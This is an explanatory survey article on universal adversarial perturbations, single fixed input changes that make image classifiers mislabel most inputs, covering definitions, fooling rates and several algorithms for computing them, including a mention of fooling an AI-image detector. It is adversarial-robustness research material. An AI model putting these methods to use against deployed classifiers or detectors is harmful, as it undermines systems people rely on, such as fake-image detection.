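# Universal adversarial perturbations: single input changes that fool a classifier on most inputs

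## What makes a perturbation universal

A universal adversarial perturbation is one small, fixed change to a machine-learning model's input that alters the model's output on most inputs. The standard example is image recognition, where a neural network names the main object in a photograph. An attacker computes a single faint pattern the same size as the photograph and adds it, pixel by pixel, to many photographs. The network then names most of them differently than before, although a person can see hardly any change. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and definition and demonstrated the effect on six well-known networks. *CaptionFool* (2026), an attack on models that write captions for pictures, builds on the idea.

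Researchers had known since 2013 that for almost any single image they could compute a tiny change that made a network mislabel it. Such a perturbation is designed for only that image, so an attacker who wants to alter a new image has to solve a new optimisation problem, with full knowledge of the network. With a universal perturbation, the attacker does the computation once, in advance, and then only has to add the result to each new image.

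### Classifiers, boundaries and norms

To a classifier an image is a long list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), which makes 150,528 in all, each between 0 and 255. Mathematically the image is a point x in a space of d = 150,528 dimensions. For each of its L labels the classifier f computes a score f_k(x). The logits are these scores before the network turns them into probabilities. The classifier's output, written k̂(x), is the label with the highest score:

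k̂(x) = argmax_k f_k(x)

Most of the experiments below use ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, and test on its validation set of 50,000 images.

The decision boundary between labels i and j is the set of points where f_i(x) = f_j(x). A change to an image alters the label when it carries the point across such a boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, define the per-image perturbation r(x) as the shortest vector that does this:

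r(x) = argmin_r ‖r‖₂ subject to k̂(x + r) ≠ k̂(x)

The smallest perturbation that changes the classification of an input x is as long as the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary, and it meets that boundary at a right angle. Some attacks look for this shortest vector. Others fix a maximum perturbation size and increase the classifier's error as much as they can within that limit. In *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) find the second approach simpler and faster.

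"Size" here means one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input.

### The two conditions

Let μ be a distribution of images, in practice natural photographs. A vector v is a universal perturbation for the classifier if it meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖_p ≤ ξ
2. P_{x∼μ}( k̂(x + v) ≠ k̂(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

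The same v is used for every image x. The budget ξ is the largest size v may have under the chosen norm, and δ is the largest share of images that may keep their label. If δ = 0.2, v must change the label of at least 80% of images drawn from μ.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. The zero vector is within any size limit ξ but changes no labels. A vector large enough to hide the photograph will change most labels, but only because the photograph is no longer recognisable. A perturbation is interesting when it meets both conditions with a small ξ.

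Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set the perturbation budget at ξ = 10 for the ℓ∞ norm and ξ = 2000 for the ℓ2 norm. Each budget is about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average ImageNet validation image, which is about 250 in ℓ∞ and 50,000 in ℓ2. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, fix that 4% ratio directly in their experiments.

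The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets allow different perturbations, even at equal percentages. In a 224 by 224 image, changing each of the 150,528 numbers by exactly 10 reaches the ℓ∞ limit but gives an ℓ2 norm of about 3,900, nearly twice the ℓ2 limit. An ℓ2 budget of 2000 spread evenly over the image allows a change of only about 5 per number. Concentrated in one place, the same budget allows some sixty numbers to move across the whole range from 0 to 255, or about twenty pixels to change from black to white, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

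Papers also differ in pixel scale and perturbation budget, so a success rate means little unless the budget is given with it. Many papers store pixel values between 0 and 1, so that ξ = 10 becomes 10/255, a popular choice according to the 2021 survey. On this scale, *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) uses a budget of 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 6.0 under ℓ2, which is about 1,530 in the older units. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) uses a budget of 16 out of 255.

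A small norm is only a proxy for a perturbation that people would not notice. Co and colleagues point out that patterns varying slowly across the image tend to be more visible than fine-grained ones of the same norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe their perturbations as quasi-imperceptible, and their evidence is a set of sample pictures.

### The rates on six networks

The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation v. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one perturbation for each network and norm from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, using an iterative algorithm that adds up small per-image changes. They then measured the fooling rate on the 50,000 validation images, which they had not used to compute the perturbations.

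| Network | Fooling rate, ℓ2 (ξ = 2000) | Fooling rate, ℓ∞ (ξ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The rates on the 10,000 images used for the computation are within 2.4 percentage points of the rates on unseen images. This matters because the second condition concerns the whole distribution μ, including images that the attacker has never seen, so a vector that changed the labels of only those 10,000 images would fail it. CaffeNet and VGG-F are more vulnerable under the ℓ∞ budget, while the other four networks are more vulnerable under the ℓ2 budget.

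The figures are best read as lower bounds, because they come from an early algorithm that stops at the first vector that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports fooling rates of 98.43% on VGG-16, 97.81% on VGG-19, 93.28% on GoogLeNet and 92.90% on ResNet-152, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255. The paper also gives some reason for caution about the older figures. When it tests the 2016 method on the same network used to compute the perturbation, the fooling rate is only 55.01% on GoogLeNet and 57.36% on ResNet-152, compared with the 78.9% and 84.0% originally reported. Differences in code or in the pre-trained weights might account for the gap, which suggests that a fooling rate depends on the implementation as well as the network.

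All six networks are convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the image, and they date from 2014 to 2016. The 2025 tests target networks from the same generation, so the best-documented fooling rates are for models about a decade old.

### What a fooling rate counts

The second condition compares the classifier's predictions on the perturbed and clean images, without using the correct label. If a network classifies a husky as a wolf in the clean photograph and as a husky in the perturbed one, the fooling rate goes up, although the perturbation has corrected a mistake. The size of the mistake does not matter either. A tabby cat reclassified as a "tiger cat" counts as much as one reclassified as a "shower curtain", the example that opens the paper by Co and colleagues.

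The error rate E is the share of perturbed images that the network mislabels. It differs from the fooling rate F by at most e, the error rate on clean images. An image that the network labels correctly when clean adds equally to F and E, because any change of label makes it wrong. The two measures can therefore differ only on images that the network already mislabels. The choice between them hardly matters for a network with a clean error of 5%, but it can matter for the ImageNet networks of the 2010s, which had clean errors of 20 to 30%.

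Co and colleagues measure success against the true label and call the result the universal evasion rate. On Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google, random noise with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 has a median universal evasion rate of 27.0%, but they also report that the network mislabels 22.3% of the images with no noise. Their actual attack uses Perlin noise, a computer graphics method for generating natural-looking textures, and its best single pattern reaches 73.2%.

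Hayes and Danezis define a universal perturbation as one that changes the classifier's predicted label on most inputs, as in the 2016 paper, but they report error rates instead of fooling rates. When they run the 2016 method against VGG-19 under ℓ∞, they get an error rate of 82.3%, compared with a fooling rate of 77.8% in the original paper. Their VGG-19 misclassifies about 29% of clean images, and they used a different split of the data, so the two numbers are compatible and the gap doesn't show that the attack was stronger in either paper.

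Often an attacker wants a particular wrong answer. The targeted fooling rate is the share of inputs that end up with one label t chosen beforehand:

P_{x∼μ}( k̂(x + v) = t )

Park and colleagues use the same quantity and call it the attack success rate. It is above zero even without a perturbation, because some images already have the label t. In their experiments, ImageNet images are sorted into ten broad classes, so chance level is 10%. With 1,000 equally common labels, it would be 0.1%.

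The untargeted rate does not measure which labels the perturbed images receive. In experiments by Co and colleagues on Inception v3, one pattern has a universal evasion rate of 61.8%, and 37.8% of the images it affects are labeled "window screen", or roughly 23% of all images. Another has nearly the same evasion rate, 58.9%, but only 6.0% of the images it affects are labeled "quilt", its most frequent label. This difference matters to an attacker who needs one specific output.

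A perturbation is universal if the same pattern fools the classifier on most images, so universality should be judged by the success rate of a single pattern. Co and colleagues also report a weaker measure, the share of images that at least one pattern defeats when an attacker can try a thousand patterns on every image. On Inception v3, their Perlin patterns together defeat 93.6% of images, while the best single pattern defeats 73.2%. With random noise, the best single pattern defeats about 27% and all the patterns together defeat 46.8%.

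### Many inputs, many models

The word "universal" in the definition refers to inputs. Both conditions involve only a fixed classifier k̂. The ability to fool networks that weren't used to compute the perturbation is a separate property, called transfer.

Co and colleagues classify perturbations by whether they generalise over images and over models. A per-image perturbation may fool only one model, or it may transfer, so that the same altered image fools several. A universal perturbation may work only on the model it came from, or it may also work on other models, in which case they call it cross-model universal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that some of their universal perturbations carry over to other architectures to a fair degree, and call these doubly universal. In a 2025 paper, Zhang, Xu and colleagues call generalisation over images cross-sample universality and generalisation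 over models cross-model transferability.

The distinction matters in practice because the two properties call for different kinds of access. An attacker can use a network's weights to obtain a high fooling rate on that network. If the weights are secret, the attacker usually has to compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers.

### Patches

A change can also work on most images without being small. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on faintness altogether. Their attack replaces part of the image with a conspicuous sticker and leaves the rest alone. To make the sticker p they take many training images x, paste p into each at a random location l with a random rotation and scaling t, and adjust it by gradient descent so as to raise the average log-probability of a chosen label ŷ:

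p̂ = argmax_p E_{x,t,l} [ log Pr( ŷ | A(p, x, l, t) ) ]

Here A(p, x, l, t) is the image with the transformed sticker pasted in. Because the average is over images, the sticker has to work across different backgrounds. In the paper's demonstration, VGG-16 labels a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, the label changes to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

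The patch is universal over scenes and targeted, but it breaks the first of the two conditions, the limit on the perturbation's size. A sticker that covers a tenth of a 224 by 224 image and changes the pixel values there by 100 on average has an ℓ2 norm of about 12,000, six times the budget of 2000, and under ℓ∞ it may change a pixel by the full 255. Brown and colleagues note that the earlier universal perturbations had to change every pixel. They also made camouflaged patches with a norm constraint, but that constraint keeps the sticker close to a chosen design, such as a tie-dye pattern, rather than keeping the image close to the original.

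Their case for dropping the budget is that many systems run without a person checking each input, so an attacker may not need to hide. This is a fair objection to treating small norms as the whole security problem, but it doesn't answer the scientific question about them. A large bright object might confuse any recogniser that has to name one thing per picture, whereas a 4% change spread over the whole image should not. Patches also work on newer networks than those of 2017. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, found that patch attacks developed for convolutional networks carry over to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small tiles, though how well the transformers resisted depended strongly on their pre-training.

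### A classifier that one vector can only half defeat

The definition runs into a problem with linear classifiers that have two labels. Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, with the label plus where the score is positive and minus otherwise. Adding v changes the score of every x by the same amount, w·v. If w·v is negative, plus points near enough to the boundary cross it and become minus, while minus points move further from the boundary. Reversing v has the opposite effect. A single vector can therefore change labels in only one class, so if the classes are equally common, its fooling rate cannot exceed 50%, whatever its size.

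In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues distinguish a universal vector from a universal direction. A direction succeeds on x if the classifier gives either x + v or x − v a different label from x. For the linear classifier, a long enough v along w succeeds on every point, because either adding or subtracting v moves the point across the boundary. They use this looser notion to study classifiers with flat boundaries and return to the single vector for curved ones.

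The 50% ceiling belongs to the case of two labels. With L labels and linear scores f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k, adding v raises the score of label k by w_k·v, again by the same amount for every image. Let t be the label that gains most. An image that already has the label t keeps it, because every rival gains less. Those images are out of reach, and they may be the only ones: if the weight vectors are linearly independent, a large enough v sends every other image to t. The fooling rate can then rise to one minus the share of the rarest label. For two balanced labels that is one half, and for 1,000 balanced labels 99.9%. (This says nothing about how large v has to be, and the budget may well bite first.)

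The ceiling also does not hold for two-label classifiers that are not linear. If a classifier's labels alternate in parallel stripes of equal width, shifting every point across by exactly one stripe changes every label. Whether a single short vector can do something similar to a real network depends on the shape of the network's decision boundaries near the data.

For detectors with two outputs, it is better to measure the fooling rate on each class separately. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) reports an attack on a detector of AI-generated images in which a single perturbation, confined to a band at the edge of the picture, makes the detector pass about 35% of fake images as real. If all the real images kept their label, the fooling rate over an equal mix of real and fake images would be only about 18%, but 35% is the relevant number for someone who wants to slip fakes past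 the detector.

### How many inputs are "most"

The same attack's 35% success rate falls short of most inputs, but the paper still calls the perturbation universal. Other papers do the same. The 2021 survey by Zhang, Benz and colleagues lists universal attacks at comparable budgets with success rates from 97.4% on VGG-16 to 37.3% on ResNet-152, the lower figure for a method that does not use the original training images. Hayes and Danezis require the share of unaffected images to be much smaller than one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put "most" in quotation marks and let the user choose δ.

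Park and colleagues say in a footnote that there is no natural cut-off at which a perturbation becomes universal, and that the right threshold depends on context. This seems correct, since an attacker who can submit the same request a hundred times may be content with a 5% success rate, while one who gets a single attempt may want 95%. To avoid choosing a threshold, they also suggest treating universality as a constraint on the attacker, who must use the same perturbation for every input, and reporting how often it succeeds as a result. Under this reading, a perturbation with a low success rate is still universal.

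Universality is also a matter of degree in the range of inputs a perturbation covers. Park and colleagues compute perturbations from sets of K images, with K running from 1, the per-image case, to 256. They also restrict the sets to a single class, such as dogs, or to a single breed, and call the results class-universal perturbations. A vector that works on dogs may have little effect on trucks. The distribution μ is therefore as much a part of the claim as ξ and δ, and a fooling rate measured on ImageNet photographs may not hold for other images.

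## Computing one perturbation from a set of images

A universal perturbation v must fool the classifier on most inputs from the distribution μ, but an attacker has only a finite set of images X = {x_1, …, x_m}. The methods below search for a v within the budget ξ that changes the predicted labels of many images in X, in the hope that it also works on other images. Most need the network's weights because they use gradients, the derivatives of the network's scores with respect to the input. Query-based and evolutionary searches use only the network's outputs. The next section covers methods that replace X with random or unrelated images.

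### The iterative algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build up v one image at a time. Their algorithm starts from v = 0 and goes through the images in X. For each image x_i it takes three steps:

1. Check whether x_i + v already has a different label from x_i. If it does, leave v as it is and go to the next image.
2. If not, find the shortest extra vector that carries the perturbed image across a decision boundary:
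 Δv_i = argmin_r ‖r‖₂ subject to k̂(x_i + v + r) ≠ k̂(x_i)
3. Add this vector to v and project the sum onto the norm ball, which means replacing it with the nearest vector that respects the budget:
 v ← P(v + Δv_i), where P(u) = argmin_{v′} ‖u − v′‖₂ subject to ‖v′‖_p ≤ ξ

After each pass through X, the algorithm measures the share of images in X whose predicted label changes when v is added. It stops when this share reaches the target 1 − δ and otherwise makes another pass.

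Step 2 starts from x_i + v instead of x_i, so the extra vector only has to cover whatever distance v has left. This is the per-image problem of the previous section with a new starting point. For a deep network the problem is not convex, and the algorithm uses an approximate solver from 2016 called DeepFool, which treats the scores as linear around the current point. If c is the label of the clean image, the distance to the boundary with a rival label k is then

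|f_k − f_c| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_c‖₂

where ∇f_k is the gradient of score k. DeepFool picks the rival with the smallest distance and moves that far in the direction ∇f_k − ∇f_c. Real boundaries are curved, so the label may not have changed yet, in which case DeepFool repeats the step from the new point.

The usual norms are ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Projection under ℓ2 scales any vector longer than ξ down to length ξ, and projection under ℓ∞ clips each entry to the range [−ξ, ξ].

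### Two images, two budgets

Suppose an input consists of only two numbers, so v = (v₁, v₂), and X contains two images. The classifier changes its label for image 1 when v₁ ≥ 1 and for image 2 when v₂ ≥ 1. The attacker wants to change both labels.

With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, one pass is enough. Image 1 keeps its label under the perturbation (0, 0), so the algorithm adds the shortest vector that changes the label, (1, 0). Image 2 keeps its label under (1, 0), so the algorithm adds (0, 1). The sum (1, 1) has a norm of √2, about 1.41, which is within the budget. Both labels have changed, so the algorithm stops.

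With a budget of 1.2, the same steps go wrong:

| Pass | Image | v after the push | v after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 2 | (1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85) |
| 2 | 1 | (1, 0.85) | (0.91, 0.78) |
| 2 | 2 | (0.91, 1) | (0.81, 0.89) |
| 3 | 1 | (1, 0.89) | (0.90, 0.80) |
| 3 | 2 | (0.90, 1) | (0.80, 0.89) |

At the end of the first pass, v = (0.85, 0.85), which changes neither label. In later passes, v settles into a cycle between about (0.89, 0.80) and (0.80, 0.89), so the algorithm runs forever.

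No vector of length 1.2 can change both labels, since that takes a length of at least 1.41. But (1, 0) has length 1 and changes one of the two, which would be enough if the target fooling rate were 50%. The algorithm reaches (1, 0) in its first step but then discards it, because it measures the fooling rate only at the end of a pass. So the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, and it can finish with a worse vector than one it has already reached. An attacker can guard against both problems by limiting the number of passes and keeping the best v found.

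The example is harder than the real case because its two pushes are at right angles, so neither contributes to the other. In ImageNet networks, the pushes for different images have much in common, for reasons a later section examines. Checking each image against the running total still matters. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead added up the per-image perturbations for CaffeNet and scaled the sum to the same norm as the algorithm's v, the sum fooled the network on far fewer images.

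The result also depends on the order of the images. Five runs on GoogLeNet, each with X shuffled differently, produced perturbations that look alike but are nearly perpendicular. The normalised inner product of any two is at most 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction. An attacker can therefore generate different perturbations by reshuffling X.

The algorithm is also slow because it may have to solve the problem in step 2 for every image in every pass. The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues attributes its slow convergence to this one-image-at-a-time design and to DeepFool, one of the slower per-image attacks. The survey also describes an improvement by Dai and Shu, who found that the shortest push is not the best one to add. Their version chooses a push in a similar direction to the previous one, which raised the fooling rate by 9%.

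### Gradient steps on small batches

The later methods drop the per-image problem. They choose a loss ℓ that is low when the attack succeeds and minimise its average over images directly:

v* = argmin_v E_{x∼X}[ ℓ(x + v) ] subject to ‖v‖_p ≤ ξ

Computing the perturbation v has the same form as training a network, except that the network's weights stay fixed and v is adjusted instead, so the usual training tools apply. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) start from v = 0. In each of 1,000 iterations, they draw a random batch of 32 images, average the gradient of the loss with respect to v over the batch, update v with Adam (a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each entry of v), and scale v back to the budget.

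That last operation differs from the 2017 projection. In the pseudocode, the method multiplies the whole vector by ξ/‖v‖_p. Under ℓ∞, a single large entry therefore causes all the others to shrink, whereas the 2017 projection would clip only the large one. After scaling, at least one entry always has magnitude ξ, but many of the others can be much smaller.

For an untargeted attack on images with correct label y, the loss is

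ℓ(x + v) = max( f_y(x + v) − max_{i≠y} f_i(x + v), −κ )

The first part is the margin by which the correct label leads its strongest rival. Minimising it shrinks the lead and then reverses it. The constant −κ clamps the loss, so once the rival leads by at least κ, the gradient is zero and the image no longer influences v. Otherwise, the attack could lower the average loss by making the classifier ever more confident in wrong answers on a few easy images. The clamp directs the remaining steps to images where the rival does not yet lead by κ. Step 1 of the iterative algorithm has a similar effect, since it skips images whose labels v already changes.

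For a targeted attack with the chosen label t, the loss becomes

ℓ(x + v) = max( max_{i≠t} f_i(x + v) − f_t(x + v), −κ )

Minimising this raises the score of t and lowers that of its strongest rival. Zhang and colleagues prefer a variant that only raises the score of t at each step and uses the rival's score only to decide when to stop. They tested both versions on five networks with "sea lion" as the target and concluded that the variant was generally better. It changed more labels overall on all five networks, but its targeted fooling rate was higher on only two and lower on the other three (on AlexNet, 49.4% compared with 57.6%). The choice seems to matter less than they suggest.

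With ImageNet training images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the untargeted version reached rates of 94.3% on VGG-16, 95.0% on VGG-19, 88.9% on GoogLeNet and 90.1% on ResNet-152. The gains over the older algorithm's 2016 rates range from 6 points on ResNet-152 to 17 on VGG-19. Part of the gain may come from how the rate is measured. The 2020 paper defines its rate as the share of misclassified images, which is an error rate, but the 2021 survey lists the same figures as fooling rates.

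Papers on universal perturbations tend to introduce a new loss and a new training set-up together, so it is hard to tell which one helped. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) kept the set-up fixed and changed only the loss. It used 20,000 ImageNet images, five passes through the data, batches of 20, the Adam optimiser and an ℓ∞ budget of 10, and measured untargeted fooling rates on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

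| What the loss does | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Makes the logits of the perturbed image point away from those of the clean image (cosine similarity) | 96.1% |
| Lowers the probability of the original label (negative cross-entropy) | 94.2% |
| Does the same using the change in logits (relative cross-entropy) | 94.2% |
| Raises the activations in the hidden layers | 90.0% |
| Reduces the clamped margin of the original label | 88.3% |
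| Raises the probability of the label that was least likely on the clean image | 87.9% |

In the paper's table, the margin loss comes fifth out of six for untargeted attacks, which contradicts the opening summary's claim that it consistently does better in both targeted and untargeted attacks. It does lead for targeted attacks, averaged over eight target labels, but only with 78.1% against 76.6% and 76.7% for two cross-entropy losses. The least-likely-label loss scores poorly, which makes sense because it sends images across a distant boundary when a nearer one would do. The cosine loss has the practical advantage of not needing the images' correct labels.

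### Singular vectors of a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, ignore the labels altogether. They look for the small input change that disturbs one of the network's hidden layers the most. Let h(x) be the list of activations in that layer. For a small v, the change in the activations is approximately linear:

h(x + v) − h(x) ≈ J(x)v

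Here J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every activation with respect to every input number. The method searches for the v that maximises ‖J(x)v‖_q for a fixed ‖v‖_p. This v is called a (p, q)-singular vector of J(x), and for p = q = 2 it is the ordinary top singular vector. To get one vector for several images, the method maximises the sum of ‖J(x)v‖_q^q over the images.

*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024), a later paper in the same line, notes that the computation uses the power method. In the ordinary case, the method starts with a random v, multiplies it by the Jacobian J and then by the transpose of J, rescales the result, and repeats. Each round enlarges the part of v that lies along the direction J stretches most, until v lies almost entirely along that direction. For other values of p and q, the method also raises the entries to suitable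 powers between the multiplications. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the last operation in each round keeps only the sign of each entry, so every entry of v ends up as +ξ or −ξ. J has 150,528 columns for a 224 by 224 image, but neural network software can multiply by it without constructing it in full.

With only 64 images, Khrulkov and Oseledets obtained perturbations that fooled a network on more than 60% of 50,000 images. The rates in the 2021 survey are 52.0% on VGG-16 and 60.0% on VGG-19, well below those of the iterative algorithm, which uses 10,000 images. The objective may be part of the reason, since it measures the size of the disturbance in the layer, whether or not the label changes. It also has the same value for v and −v, because ‖J(−v)‖ = ‖Jv‖, although the two may have quite different effects on the labels.

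A related idea replaces the hidden layer with the final loss. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, compute the gradient q_i of the loss at each of N inputs and look for one direction d, of length 1, that suits them all. If the loss is smooth, moving a distance α along d raises the loss on input i by at least

α(d·q_i) − βα²/2

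where β limits how fast the gradient can change. The best α for that input is (d·q_i)/β, which gives a guaranteed increase of (d·q_i)²/(2β). The direction that maximises the average of these increases is the top eigenvector of the matrix (1/N) Σ q_i q_iᵀ. This gives the answer in a single calculation, without repeated gradient steps. However, the derivation lets α differ between inputs and even be negative, so it finds a universal direction in the sense of the previous section, not a universal vector.

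Lei and colleagues tested the eigenvector on neural networks that decode messages sent over a noisy channel, not on image classifiers. They limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to a thousandth of the received signal's. In one setting, the decoder failed on one message in 2,200 without any perturbation, one in 1,700 with random noise, one in 360 with a universal perturbation from an iterative method, and one in 150 with the eigenvector. The iterative method evidently missed a stronger perturbation within the same limit.

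### Training a network to produce perturbations

Other methods train a generator, a network that outputs a perturbation. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into an array G(z) the size of an image. The attacker scales this array to the budget, adds it to a batch of images, feeds the result to the target classifier and computes a loss. The attacker then uses the gradient to update the generator's weights instead of the perturbation itself. The scheme comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator trains against a network called the discriminator. Here the target classifier, with its weights frozen, replaces the discriminator.

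Hayes and Danezis feed 100 random numbers to a generator network. Their loss is a clamped margin on the log-probabilities plus a term proportional to ‖v‖_p, which keeps the perturbation small. Poursaeed and colleagues (2018) call their method generative adversarial perturbations. For untargeted attacks, they tried two losses, one that lowers the probability of the correct label and one that raises the probability of the least likely label.

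Mopuri and colleagues (2018) introduced a generator called NAG, short for "network for adversary generation", which is meant to produce many different perturbations. Its loss has two parts:

L = −log(1 − p_c(x + v)) + λL_d

The first part falls as the classifier's probability p_c for the original label c falls. The second, L_d, measures variety. The method adds two different generated perturbations to the same image and rewards the generator when the classifier's internal features for the two results are far apart. Without such a term, a generator could return the same vector for every z.

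In the 2021 survey's table, the method of Poursaeed and colleagues reaches 83.7% on VGG-16, 80.1% on VGG-19 and 82.7% on GoogLeNet. NAG reaches 77.6%, 83.8% and 90.4% on the same networks. Both mostly improve on the iterative algorithm, but direct gradient steps beat both by more than ten points on the two VGG networks, and NAG leads by only one or two points on GoogLeNet. The survey lists the need for an extra network as a drawback of generators. Their advantage is that, once trained, they produce a new perturbation for each z with almost no computation.

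Weng and colleagues trained a generator that takes an image as input and returns a perturbation for that image. They call it universal because one trained generator serves every image, but the vector v is not fixed, so its outputs are per-image perturbations by the definition in the previous section. They report average fooling rates of up to 98.95% for the generator, compared with 94.2% for direct gradient steps with the same loss. Because the generator's perturbations are not universal in our sense, this difference doesn't show that generators find better universal perturbations.

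### Perturbations for chosen classes

An attack that changes nearly every label is easy to notice. A more discreet attacker may want to affect only one class of images, for example to make a classifier misclassify one kind of road sign as another while it classifies everything else correctly. The attacker still adds a single fixed vector to every image, but it should change the labels of only the chosen class.

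Benz and colleagues (2020) call such vectors double-targeted perturbations, because the attacker chooses both the source class s and the label t that its images should receive. The method splits the training images into X_s, the images of the source class, and X_r, the rest, and minimises

L = L_t(X_s) + α·L_ce(X_r)

L_t is a sum over the source images of two margins:

max( f_c(x + v) − max_{i≠c} f_i(x + v), 0 ) + max( max_{i≠t} f_i(x + v) − f_t(x + v), −κ )

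The first margin drops to zero when the original label c loses its lead. The second keeps falling until t leads all other labels by κ. L_ce is the cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers, and it keeps the remaining images correctly classified. The same v affects both groups of images, so the two terms conflict, and α sets the balance between them. Class-discriminative perturbations, a second method from 2020, extend the scheme to several source classes.

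The class-universal perturbations of Park and colleagues, by contrast, are not constrained in how they affect the other classes. For a class-restricted attack, the reader needs to know both the success rate on the source class and the damage to all the other classes, rather than a single fooling rate, because an attacker can improve either one at the expense of the other.

### Searching without gradients

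All the methods so far need the network's weights. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who can submit images to a classifier and sees only the top label for each. At each step, the search changes one colour channel of v along a randomly placed diagonal line of pixels. It tries both adding and subtracting this change, rescales each result to the budget, tests the two candidates on all the images in X, and keeps whichever changes more labels. Each step also includes a share of the earlier accepted changes, so that successive steps don't cancel out. The search uses diagonal lines because the first layers of convolutional networks respond strongly to stripes.

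The paper compares this query-based search with the iterative algorithm and the singular-vector method on VGG-16, giving each 500 images. The query-based search changed 77.4% of labels, the iterative algorithm 57.8% and the singular vectors 56.4%, although the last two had access to the network's weights. The result is less surprising given how the test was set up. All three perturbations have an ℓ2 norm of about 3,900 to 4,300, roughly twice the ℓ2 limit used in 2016 and about the largest that an ℓ∞ limit of 10 allows. The query-based search is limited only in ℓ2 norm, so it can concentrate its changes on some pixels, while the other two had to spread theirs evenly if they kept their usual ℓ∞ limit. Also, 500 images is a small number for the iterative algorithm.

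The search needs no gradients, but it needs many queries. With 500 images, two candidates per step and 1,000 steps, it may send the classifier a million images. Wu and colleagues leave query counts out of their comparison because, they say, the competing universal methods are not black-box. A real service might well notice or charge for a million requests, although the attacker runs the search only once and can then use the perturbation on any number of images.

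Wu and colleagues tested an evolutionary search, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, which draws candidate perturbations from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards those that work best. On MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, its perturbation fooled the classifier on 68.4% of images, compared with 83.1% for the stripe search and 44.9% for random sampling at similar norms.

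Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 50 candidate perturbations and breeds new ones from the best. In each generation, the algorithm scores every candidate Δ by

fitness = Γ(Δ) − λ max(0, ‖Δ‖ − ε)

where Γ is the misclassification rate on a batch of 64 images and the second term is a penalty for exceeding the size limit ε. New candidates inherit each number at random from one of two parents, and a small fraction of the numbers then mutate to new random values. The limit ε tightens over 64 generations, and the batch of images changes every four generations so that the perturbation does not specialise in one batch. The algorithm does not carry the best candidate over automatically. When it did, a large perturbation from the first generation stayed in front and blocked all progress.

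The search ran on GoogLeNet alone. The resulting perturbation reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6% on GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50, and from 81.1% to 58.2% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. An earlier evolutionary attack by Gupta and colleagues (2024) took 1,408 rounds to reduce GoogLeNet's accuracy to 44.6%, with a mean squared change of 394 per pixel value. The 2026 attack took 64 generations and kept the mean squared change below 50. The ℓ2 norm was about 7,700 for the earlier attack and at most about 2,700 for the 2026 attack.

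Evolution contributed less to the misclassification rate than it appears from these numbers. In an example run, the rate on the batch was 51.6% in the first generation, when the candidates were still mostly random, and 54.7% in the last. In the same kind of run, the norm fell by more than half. Evolution mainly shrank a large, crude perturbation without losing its effect. The accuracy figures can't be used as fooling rates, since on GoogLeNet the two measures could differ by as much as its clean error of 30.2%.

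### Rates and costs side by side

VGG-16 is the network for which the most methods have a published rate.

| Method | Needs | Images | Rate on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative algorithm, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Gradients | 10,000 | 78.3% |
| Singular vectors, Khrulkov and Oseledets | Derivatives of a hidden layer | 64 | 52.0% |
| Generator, Poursaeed and colleagues | Gradients | ImageNet training images | 83.7% |
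| NAG | Gradients | ImageNet training images | 77.6% |
| Small batches, Zhang and colleagues | Gradients | Up to 32,000 | 94.3% |
| Query-based search, Wu and colleagues | Top labels only | 500 | 77.4% |

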